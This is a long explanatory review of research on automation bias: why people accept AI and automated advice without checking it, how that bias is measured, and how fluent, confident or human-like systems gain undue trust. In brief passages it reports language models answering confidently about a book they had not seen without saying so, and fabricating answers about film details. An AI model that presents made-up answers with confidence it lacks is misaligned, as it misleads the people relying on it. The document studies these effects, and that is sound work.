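# Automation bias: why people follow AI recommendations without checking them, and what becomes of the human in charge

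## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports, or fails to report, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying aircraft pilots, and researchers have since looked for it in medicine, personnel selection, public administration and military decisions. It matters because organisations often let a machine do a task and keep a person beside it to catch its mistakes.

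Automation bias appeared in an early laboratory experiment in which students watched a simulated flight display, with four gauges in one corner and messages from an automated monitoring aid in another. The experimenter told them beforehand that the aid sometimes erred but the gauges never did. In some cases, the aid reported that a gauge had entered its red zone and directed the student to press the corresponding button, although the gauge on the same screen was in its normal range. Students followed wrong directives like this one about two times in three. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies of how people use automated aids.

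Pressing the button is an error of commission, because the student acts on the system's wrong advice although contrary evidence was available. In an error of omission, the student misses a problem, such as a gauge entering the red zone, because the system did not flag it. This error is harder to see because the student takes no action. A radiologist makes an error of commission by calling a healthy breast suspicious because an AI system rated the mammogram that way, and an error of omission by passing over a tumour that the system left unmarked.

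Automation bias is a way of deciding that comes before either error. Someone who accepts a correct recommendation without looking at the evidence has relied on the system just as the student did, even though no error results. Experimenters therefore mix wrong advice in with the right, because unchecked acceptance can be detected only when the advice is wrong.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. Nobody can check everything, so a person who seldom inspects a device that fails once in ten thousand uses may be dividing attention sensibly, and one missed failure does not prove complacency. Over-reliance and under-reliance, by contrast, describe results case by case. A person over-relies by following a system where it is wrong and the person could have done better, and under-relies by rejecting its advice where it is right and the person is wrong.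 The same person can do both, and a warning to be more sceptical may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

Automation bias arises mostly in what engineers call supervisory roles, where the machine does the work and a person watches, approves or intervenes. Examples include the operator of an automated chemical plant and a programmer who approves, one after another, the commands that an AI agent (a language-model system that uses tools to take actions over many steps) proposes to run.

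The term has also entered legislation. The European Union's AI Act, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes it, requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems can remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of such a system. That wording covers automatic reliance even when the output is right, whereas most experiments count only the errors that follow when it is wrong.

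### From control rooms to cockpits

Bainbridge (1983) described the problem with supervisory work in a classic paper, *Ironies of Automation*, before the term "automation bias" was in use. The paper dealt with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers who think the human operator is unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave the operator an arbitrary set of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. The operator's job is then usually to monitor the automatic system and take over when it is not working.

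Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent a year watching may have become an inexperienced one, and operators have to intervene when something has already gone wrong and the process needs more skill than usual. They also lack knowledge of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must step in at once has no time to do this.

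Bainbridge saw two problems with asking a person to watch over an automated system. The first is that people are known to lose attention when little happens on a screen. Making operators keep a log is not much help, she observed, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The second problem would remain even if the operator stayed alert. The company installed the computer because it takes more into account and decides better or faster than a person. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company turned to a computer because human judgement was inadequate to the task, it is unclear what standard the operator is supposed to apply.

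She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Some people who supervise automation would rather do the work themselves than rely on it.

*Ironies of Automation* argued from engineering practice and older studies of vigilance, but contained no experiment on whether people accept a computer's wrong advice when the right answer is in view. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, ran such experiments in the following decade. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias by the errors that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. They tested pilots of aircraft with electronic displays in simulated flights where the pilots could make errors of omission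 and of commission. Professional experience did not prevent these errors. In one simulation, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine shut it down, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

Cockpit studies of this kind lacked a comparison, so they could not show whether a pilot who missed a fault that the computer did not announce would have caught it without a computer. To test this, Skitka gave 80 undergraduates eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. The students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered their red zones. Across the flights, 100 events called for a response. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended the response,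 and the other half had only their instruments. The aid was right on 88 events, gave no prompt for six, and gave a directive that contradicted the gauges or the map for the other six.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. (Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent in her discussion, but her reported average implies 59.) The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives; 23 per cent of them followed all six, and one student followed none. On average, the aided students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81 or 82 per cent, below the true figure of 94. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

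A follow-up with 144 students compared people working alone with two-person crews who shared the monitoring. Adding a co-pilot made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Telling people that they must verify every directive had no reliable effect, and neither did printing the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were taught about automation bias and the two kinds of error made fewer errors of commission, on average 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary instructions, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

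These experiments are valuable because they include a comparison with unaided students, which a good deal of later work still lacks. However, the exact rates should not be applied to hospitals or airliners, because the participants were undergraduates earning course credit who lost nothing by being wrong, and the joystick task took most of their attention throughout.

By 2010, researchers studying monitoring had written about complacency, and those studying decision aids had written about automation bias. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both bodies of research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and argued that the two problems overlap because both stem from how people divide their attention. People with several things to do shift attention away from whatever a machine seems to be handling, so complacency appears most often when they run a manual task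 alongside an automated one. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices and concluded that neither is easy to reduce through training.

An explanation based on attention changes what an error of commission may mean. The person may never have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have looked without taking it in, as happens when someone reads a paragraph while thinking of something else. Attention explains both cases well, but is a weaker explanation when the person sees a gauge, understands the reading, and decides that the computer must be right. That decision comes from a belief about the computer, and counting errors doesn't distinguish it from the other two cases.

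### Why average accuracy hides the bias

Developers and hospitals usually judge a decision aid by whether people score better with it than without it. This comparison is incomplete, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a doctor reads 100 cases alone and gets 80 right, while an AI system gets 90 right. The doctor then reads the cases with the system's advice.

| | Cases | Doctor alone, right | Doctor with AI, right | Change |
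|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice right | 90 | 72 | 88 | +16 |
| AI advice wrong | 10 | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| All cases | 100 | 80 | 91 | +11 |

The doctor and the system together score 91, better than the doctor alone and slightly better than the system alone. The usual test correctly counts the aid as a success. But in the ten cases where the system was wrong, the doctor's correct answers fell from eight to three. Automation bias caused five more errors, all in cases where the hospital was counting on a human check. If the doctor had still answered all eight correctly, the pair would have scored 96.

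A second doctor, just as good alone, also scores 91 with the same system. This doctor gets 83 cases right where the advice is right, and keeps all eight of the original correct answers where it is wrong. The doctor shows no automation bias but under-relies on the system, turning down seven pieces of good advice. A hospital that compares the two doctors only by average accuracy would not know that the first needs to question the system more and the second less.

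The average also depends on how often the system errs, and that can change when it moves to a hospital with other patients or other scanners. In the table the doctor alone is right in 80 per cent of cases whether or not the system is. With advice, the doctor is right in 97.8 per cent of the cases where the system is right and 30 per cent of those where it is wrong. If those rates hold and p is the system's accuracy, the pair's accuracy is

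0.978 × p + 0.30 × (1 − p).

At p = 0.90 this gives 0.91. At p = 0.70 it gives 0.77, which is worse than the doctor working alone. The break-even point is near p = 0.74. Real doctors would presumably grow more cautious, but only if they noticed the extra errors.

Real data from Skitka's students show the same pattern. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events with the aid and 83.68 without it, so the aid helped overall. On the 88 events with correct prompts, the aided students got 83.03 right and the unaided students 71.85, a gain of about eleven. Subtracting these scores from the totals shows that, on the twelve planted failures, the aided students got about 5.6 right and the unaided students about 11.8, a loss of about six.

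A researcher who separates right advice from wrong must still choose a denominator for the rate of automation bias. The five lost cases in the table are 5 per cent of all cases, 50 per cent of those in which the system erred, and 62.5 per cent of the eight in which the system erred and the doctor alone would have been right. All three are valid rates of automation bias, but comparing rates with different denominators is meaningless.

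Medical studies often count negative consultations, cases in which a person abandons a correct first judgement to follow wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted them among 28 trained pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Average performance rose. The rate of negative consultations was about 7 per cent, within the range of 6 to 11 per cent that earlier studies had found in other medical fields. The two-week gap keeps people from simply remembering their first answers, but an expert who judges the same image twice without advice will sometimes give two different answers. Some of the 7 per cent may therefore be ordinary inconsistency that happened to move towards the system's estimate.

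### How far a judgement moves

Counting overturned answers suits decisions with two outcomes. When the answer is a number, a person can move part of the way towards the advice, and the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 40 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the system's figure is 60, and the pathologist settles on 50. The estimate has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. A pathologist who went down to 30 would have a weight of −0.5, which suggests active distrust. One who overshot the advice and went up to 80 would have a weight of 2.

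This connects automation bias to anchoring, the tendency for a value or answer seen first to influence a later judgement. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people move about 30 per cent of the way towards outside advice on average, whereas 50 per cent would generally be sensible if the advice is well meant and independent of their own estimate. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system moved about 54 per cent of the way on average. On that evidence, people usually give advice too little weight, and the general practitioners were close to the sensible figure.

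A weight of 0.5 does not prove bias, because it measures how far someone moved toward the advice, not whether they should have. If the true share of tumour cells was 60 per cent, moving from 40 to 50 halved the pathologist's error. If it was 40 per cent, the same move made a correct estimate wrong by 10 points. To detect over-reliance, a researcher must calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice. Someone who can tell the two apart will give the bad advice less weight, while someone with automation bias will give both about the same.

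The formula also has technical problems. When the first answer matches the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so cases of perfect agreement drop out. Many researchers also reset values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which makes the statistics tidier but hides the people who moved away from the advice and those who moved past it. An alternative formula divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. This keeps every result between 0 and 1 but loses the direction of the movement. The pathologist who moved away from the advice, from 40 to 30, would score 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 0.25, which would look like mild acceptance.

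Rosbach and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that estimates how much the first answer and the advice each contribute to the final one while allowing for differences between people. The system's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. Time pressure increased the weight of the system's figure, but the expert's estimate still counted for slightly more. Time pressure did not raise the number of negative consultations, but when they occurred under time pressure, the final answers were further from the truth, a harm that a study counting only overturned answers would have missed.

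### What counts as enough evidence

Another approach uses signal detection theory, which was developed for tasks in which a person must decide whether something is there, such as a tumour in a scan. It measures separately how well the person can tell presence from absence and how readily they say yes.

Two measures use the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F. H is the share of cases with a tumour in which the person reports one, and F is the share of cases without a tumour in which the person reports one anyway. The function z converts each proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

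d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The first, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is sensitivity. It increases as the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate widens, and a value of zero means the person is guessing. The second, c, is the threshold, or criterion. A value of zero means the person favors neither answer, a positive value means they need a lot of evidence before saying yes, and a negative value means they need little.

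A reader with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms has a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 0. A second reader with 93 per cent hits and 31 per cent false alarms has about the same sensitivity and a threshold near −0.5. In a group where five patients in eight have a tumour, both readers are right 84 per cent of the time. But the second reader sends nearly twice as many healthy people for further tests and misses fewer than half as many tumours. Which reader is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which accuracy does not measure.

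Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to test whether AI recommendations change people's standard of evidence. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words, which included deliberately misleading clues, and judged whether a given theme was present. They did ten rounds with feedback and ten without. One group had no help. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, a large language model. Of these, one got only the recommendation, another also got an explanation with signs of uncertainty, and the third could explore alternative readings. The fifth group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Benk and Miller fixed the system's outputs in advance so that 70 per cent were right.

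Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold did. Compared with the unaided group, it was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.21 lower with the alternatives added, and 0.34 lower with an explanation. With only the exploratory tools, the threshold was not significantly different from the unaided group's (a difference of 0.09). In the groups that got a recommendation alone or with an explanation, the threshold also fell further between the first ten rounds and the last ten. Participants who knew more about such puzzles discriminated better, but their thresholds shifted just as much as everyone else's.

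The standard of evidence dropped most when people were given an explanation, although developers often add explanations in the hope that users will check more carefully. People with only the exploratory tools kept a steadier threshold but took longer, about 49 seconds per decision compared with about 29 for those with a bare recommendation.

The baseline threshold in this experiment was 1.16, which is very cautious, and even after the largest shift people were still reluctant to say that a theme was present. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and themes are present half the time, the best threshold is zero, so the recommendations moved people towards it. Benk and Miller object that the threshold moved with the design of the interface, and that neither the users nor anyone watching their accuracy would have known. This would be serious for a forensic analyst deciding whether a file matches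 a suspect (their own example), because a lower threshold means more false accusations. It is unclear whether forensic analysts would shift as these participants did. The participants were lay people solving puzzles, 20 rounds each, and the "experts" among them were people who knew more about the task.

A shift in threshold is an average over right and wrong recommendations, so it is not quite the same as automation bias. Someone could keep a steady threshold overall and still defer to the system when it errs. The signal-detection measures therefore work best alongside a separate count for wrong advice, as in the table of 100 cases.

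### Whether the machine makes the difference

The studies so far compare people who have a machine's advice with people who have none. This shows the effect of the advice, but not whether people defer to it because it comes from a machine. A junior doctor who hears a consultant's wrong opinion will often abandon a correct one, and a number can pull an estimate towards it whatever its source. If the same wrong advice does as much damage when it is attributed to a colleague, the problem is deference to advice in general, and measures aimed at people's beliefs about computers would not address it.

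Testing this requires a third group. One group works alone, a second gets advice that the experimenter attributes to an AI system, and a third gets the same advice, in the same words and at the same moment, attributed to a person. In the example of the ten cases where the AI system was wrong, the doctor was right in eight when working alone and in three with the system's advice. If a colleague had given the same ten wrong opinions and the doctor had been right in four, then four of the five additional errors would be due to receiving wrong advice from any source, and one to the belief that the advice came from a machine. All five errors matter to the patients, and so a hospital has reason to care about the total, but the split matters a great deal to psychologists and to anyone choosing a remedy.

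Experiments that compare human and machine advice have to make both advisers seem equally competent. Otherwise, researchers attribute to automation a difference that may come from perceived competence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied national security decisions made with aids described as human or AI, and as highly competent or less so. The description of the aid's competence affected what people did, as did the difficulty of the task and their general trust in AI. The label "AI system" therefore does not have one fixed effect, and when an experiment doesn't state how competent the aid is, participants make their own assumptions.

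Skitka's experiment compared students who had an automated aid with students who had no assistant. The unaided group's results show that the aided students could have caught the events they missed, and that having the aid caused them to miss those events. But a human assistant who called out events and occasionally forgot one might have had the same effect. The experiment therefore can't support her conclusion that automation bias is unique to automated settings.

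### The summary of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad expert assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It treats the older findings from aviation and monitoring, that people missed problems and followed wrong advice, as established for systems that did not use AI. For AI systems, it finds evidence of the same bias in highly automated tasks and in assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It also says that evidence from tasks with generative AI has accumulated since the previous edition of January 2025.

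It also extends the idea to writing, describing an experiment in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions the model suggested, both in the text and in their own views afterwards. The usual method of counting errors is hard to apply here because an opinion seldom has a correct answer. An experimenter can measure how far people shifted, as with the weight of advice, but needs some other reason to call the shift a mistake.

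In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants annotated material with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. Extra effort would discourage people from correcting a colleague's suggestions too, so the finding about attitudes is better evidence of a bias about machines in particular.

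The *Report* gives no single figure for the size of the bias, because its strength and duration appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions. The omission seems right, since the choice of denominator alone can greatly change the measured rate. The *Report* also notes that independent researchers have little access to records of how people use chatbots in daily life, and that few studies follow the same users over long periods.

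## Why fluent, confident and human-like systems are taken for experts

People can seldom test an adviser's knowledge directly, because those who could would rarely need the advice. Instead, they rely on signs that usually accompany knowledge, such as fluency, confidence, detailed reasons, figures and professional vocabulary. These signs are fairly reliable when the adviser is a person, because they are hard to fake for long. Someone who can write a clear page about nerve pain at the back of the head, using medical terms correctly, has probably studied medicine.

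A large language model can write like an expert without having an expert's knowledge. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people who knew their subject, and the style of that writing carries over into its answers whether or not the facts do. *Doctor Fry's test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes questioning several models about a book they had no access to. None of them disclosed this, and they answered confidently. A student bluffing about an unread book usually hesitates or goes vague, which teachers learn to notice, but the models' answers showed neither sign.

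Developers can add further cues, such as a name, a voice, a face, or answers in the first person. A chatbot called Alex that writes "I would suggest" may come to seem like a person with expertise, which can lead users to defer to it. Users may also defer to a plain box that displays "risk: 87%", because they take it for an instrument, free of the moods and interests that distort human judgement. A developer who removes the name and the face to make a system seem less like a person might therefore make it seem more like an impartial instrument.

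### Confident wording, length and numbers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied a model's wording and the length of its explanations and measured how much people believed it. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some had multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2, and others had trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers also extracted the probability that the model assigned to its answer being right, which users do not normally see.

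They compared people's confidence with the model's internal confidence in two ways. Calibration error measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. The researchers sort answers into groups by the confidence they received, and compute

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence in the group − accuracy in the group|.

Suppose people are 90 per cent confident on average about 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50 per cent confident about another 40, of which 18 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.20. The other measure is discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

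When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence matched the accuracy of the answers much less closely than the models' internal confidence did. On the exam questions, this was mainly because participants were overconfident. Their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones scored between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, slightly better than guessing, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' internal confidence therefore contained some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

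A second experiment presented answers in nine versions. Each began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. With GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones, while answers without an explanation had about nine words. Readers' confidence closely followed the stated certainty, which means that they understood expressions of doubt and took them seriously. Expressing doubt is therefore a possible remedy for designers to use, provided that it matches the model's real chance of error. But readers also believed answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and those with short ones more than those with none, although their discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was no better with a long explanation (0.54) than with none (0.57).

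The overconfidence in these experiments partly reflects the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the range of the models' internal confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55 per cent of its set and PaLM2 on 50 per cent. A participant who assumed that the model was as accurate as usual would therefore look overconfident. The discrimination result is more robust, because it depends on how people rank answers, not on how highly they rate them overall. However, it applies to readers who know little about the subject. On the exam questions, participants agreed with the model in 82 per cent of their answers. When they disagreed, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. A long explanation might have helped a physicist find a mistake that a nine-word answer would have hidden, but to someone who can't follow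 the physics, the extra hundred words only make the answer look expert.

In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, explanations lowered people's standard of evidence more than recommendations alone did, which fits this result. In both cases, people seem to trust a recommendation somewhat more because it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation contains.

A confident tone carries a little information. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants perceived genuine answers as more confident than hallucinations (answers that a model has made up), and hallucinations as more confident than refusals. They rated the confidence of definite answers about the same whether or not the system also refused some questions, so its refusals did not make it seem surer when it did answer.

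A model's confidence may be a worse guide to its reliability when given as a number than when expressed in words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty in 14 per cent of cases when it answered in words, in 27 per cent when it could show doubt by abstaining, and in 80 per cent when it had to choose a number on a scale where 5 meant certain. A user would therefore be wrong to regard this model's "5 out of 5" as more careful than its "probably". The experiment tested only the model's output, so it doesn't measure how much more people believe a number than a phrase.

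### Medical answers as lay people see them

A professional tone ought to matter in medicine, where readers often have no other evidence to judge an answer by. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the online platform HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. (NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.) Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer, and the researchers used these judgements to class 56 per cent of the answers as high accuracy and 44 per cent as low. They then selected 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 answers by doctors. Each experiment had about 100 participants, who each saw ten questions with one answer apiece.

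In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They did about as well as chance, guessing correctly for 50 per cent of doctors' answers, 53 per cent of accurate AI answers and 50 per cent of inaccurate AI answers. But they were fairly confident in their guesses, at about 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, and no less confident when they were wrong. In the second experiment, other participants rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

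| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants rated accurate AI answers higher than doctors' answers on validity, trustworthiness and completeness. They also rated inaccurate AI answers slightly higher than the doctors', but those differences were small enough to be due to chance. They said they would follow all three kinds of advice about equally.

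This may be because participants found the AI answers easier to understand. Length cannot explain it, because the answers averaged between 40 and 47 words, with no significant difference between the groups, and a standard readability formula did not distinguish them either. The published examples suggest why the AI answers seemed clearer. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor replied in clipped notes that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the usual treatment is a drainage tube. The AI answered in one smooth sentence that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The doctor's answer contains far more medical information but is harder to read.

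The claim that lay people over-trust inaccurate advice needs some qualification. An answer was classed as "low accuracy" even if most of the physicians judged it "maybe" accurate, so these answers were not necessarily false. Some may also have been put in that class partly because the physicians knew they came from AI. When Shekar and colleagues asked three of the original four physicians to assess the doctors' answers as well, these three, who knew the sources, rated the AI answers significantly lower. Six others who did not know the sources found no significant difference in accuracy, strength or completeness. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients, and GPT-3 is now a very old model. The experiment does provide good evidence that readers without medical training could not tell the sources apart, and that an answer's weaknesses did little to lower their opinion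 of it.

### When a chatbot seems like a person

Some research supports the common worry that human-like design creates misplaced trust. Studies cited in *In-Situ Mode* (2024) found that a synthetic voice makes a conversational system seem more human than text alone does. They also found that when a system spoke as "I", people perceived its information as more accurate and the risk as lower in settings such as advice about medication. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), which reviews similar findings on first-person and emotive language, adds that these cues can backfire by raising expectations, so that a single failure may leave the user angrier and less satisfied. The effect of hedging also depends on the audience, since Americans tend to hear "maybe" as polite while Koreans tend to hear it as evasive.

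*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) found no such general effect on trust. The researchers had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday topics, and all of them knew it was an AI system. The researchers varied the chatbot's design and its sociability independently. Some participants met a chatbot with a human emoji, a name such as Alex, an informal tone and uneven response times, while others met one with a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. Sociability ranged from a factual manner to warmth, empathy and friendly follow-up questions.

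Participants rated the most human-like version of the chatbot 0.39 points more human-like, on a five-point scale, than the least human-like one, and sent it more messages. But in a game with real rewards, they entrusted practically the same number of points, out of 100, to each version (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations). Further tests ruled out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. Ratings of competence and intelligence did not change either.

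Results in some countries differed from the average. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, and Japanese participants reported less when it had the human-like design without the warmth. These differences are only suggestive, because about 100 people per country used each version.

Entrusting points to a chatbot tests whether people expect it to treat them fairly, not whether they believe what it writes about a drug. A chat about food also reveals little about people who ask for advice in a crisis, or who come to treat a chatbot as an authority over their lives. The unchanged competence ratings are therefore more relevant here, although they may have had little room to rise. In a related survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that 90 per cent already rated a chatbot as at least somewhat intelligent. When asked to say in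 their own words what had made it seem human or not, 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 24 per cent mentioned whether it understood their point of view. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness or a soul. If a chatbot seems human mainly because it converses smoothly, giving it a name and an emoji may not add much.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, varied a chatbot's warmth and competence independently, instructing it to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each. Fifty-eight participants, mostly students, went through all nine combinations and rated each on seven-point scales. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points, and the same step in warmth raised it by 0.6. Competence had no significant effect on how human the chatbot seemed, while warmth raised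 that rating by 1.3 points, so a chatbot can seem more human without seeming much more expert.

This helps to explain why the six-country experiment found no increase in trust, since it made the chatbot friendlier and more personal without making it seem more capable. Kadambi and colleagues' chatbot presumably gave less useful answers when instructed to be incompetent, so their study does not show that people trust appearances alone. Their sample was also small, and almost all the effect of competence appeared between the minimal and medium levels.

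Writers can also make a system seem human by saying that it "thinks" or "decides", and critics often object when AI companies and journalists do this. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested on 815 people whether such language changes readers' opinions. Participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written in either human or neutral terms. Before and after reading, they answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society. The choice of language made no substantial difference to their answers. A separate group's opinions did shift after reading articles about catastrophic risks from AI, so the questionnaire was able to detect a change.

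*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) compared human-like and plain descriptions of products, with mixed results. When asked which product they would personally trust, people chose the one credited with cognition in 56.5 per cent of 642 choices. They chose products credited with agency 47.3 per cent of the time and those described with biological metaphors 47.6 per cent of the time, neither significantly different from an even split. Descriptions read in advance probably matter much less than the answers a person reads while trying to solve a problem.

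### When it seems like a machine

The label "AI" did not by itself raise trust in medical answers in a third experiment by Shekar and colleagues. It should have if people trusted machines because they thought them objective. Participants were told that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI system, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had written them. For most ratings the label made little difference. Its largest effect was on accurate AI answers, which participants found more trustworthy when they were labelled "Doctor" than under either of the other labels. The "Doctor" label did not increase trust in inaccurate AI answers. The physicians who rated AI answers lower when they knew the source were also reacting against the label.

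*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected an AI system's confident judgments when these were accusations, so neither confidence nor a machine's supposed neutrality was enough to persuade them. Horowitz and Kahn likewise found that the AI label had no single fixed effect.

The evidence for the first route is therefore better, though people respond most to apparent expertise, and a chatbot can have plenty of that while still plainly being a machine. The second route may still matter for tasks that people regard as measurement, such as reading a gauge. Medical advice is a poor test of this because patients already have a trusted human expert to compare the machine with.

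### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on what people do with an AI model's answers, rather than how much they say they trust them. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football kit or the car that a character drives, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, without being told its name. The researchers chose these questions because such details seldom appear in online text, so the model was likely to make up an answer, and it almost always did.

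In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers showed recorded wrong answers in a replication, where the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. Blank answers and random typing counted as declining, but a hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer, so some people who answered may still have had doubts.

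Three further experiments added financial incentives for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. In the last experiment, the advice appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
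|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, reminder of the stakes at each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, reminder of the stakes at each question | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, advice shown unasked | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, advice shown unasked | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Marcoccia and colleagues found that, across all the groups with no money at stake, people answered 27.5 per cent of questions correctly without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. People must have given up right answers that they knew or could have reached, because if the advice had only prompted guesses from those who would otherwise have declined to answer, the share of right answers would have stayed the same or risen a little. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake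 rated theirs at an average of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

The risk of losing money made people somewhat more careful. In Study 2 they consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions when they could lose money, compared with 5.4 when they could not. The results did not support the researchers' prediction that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on declining to answer. In Study 3, where the payment rule appeared at every question, money raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Even so, at the rates in the table, participants in Study 3 who worked alone would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions and those with AI about 36 cents, when they could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

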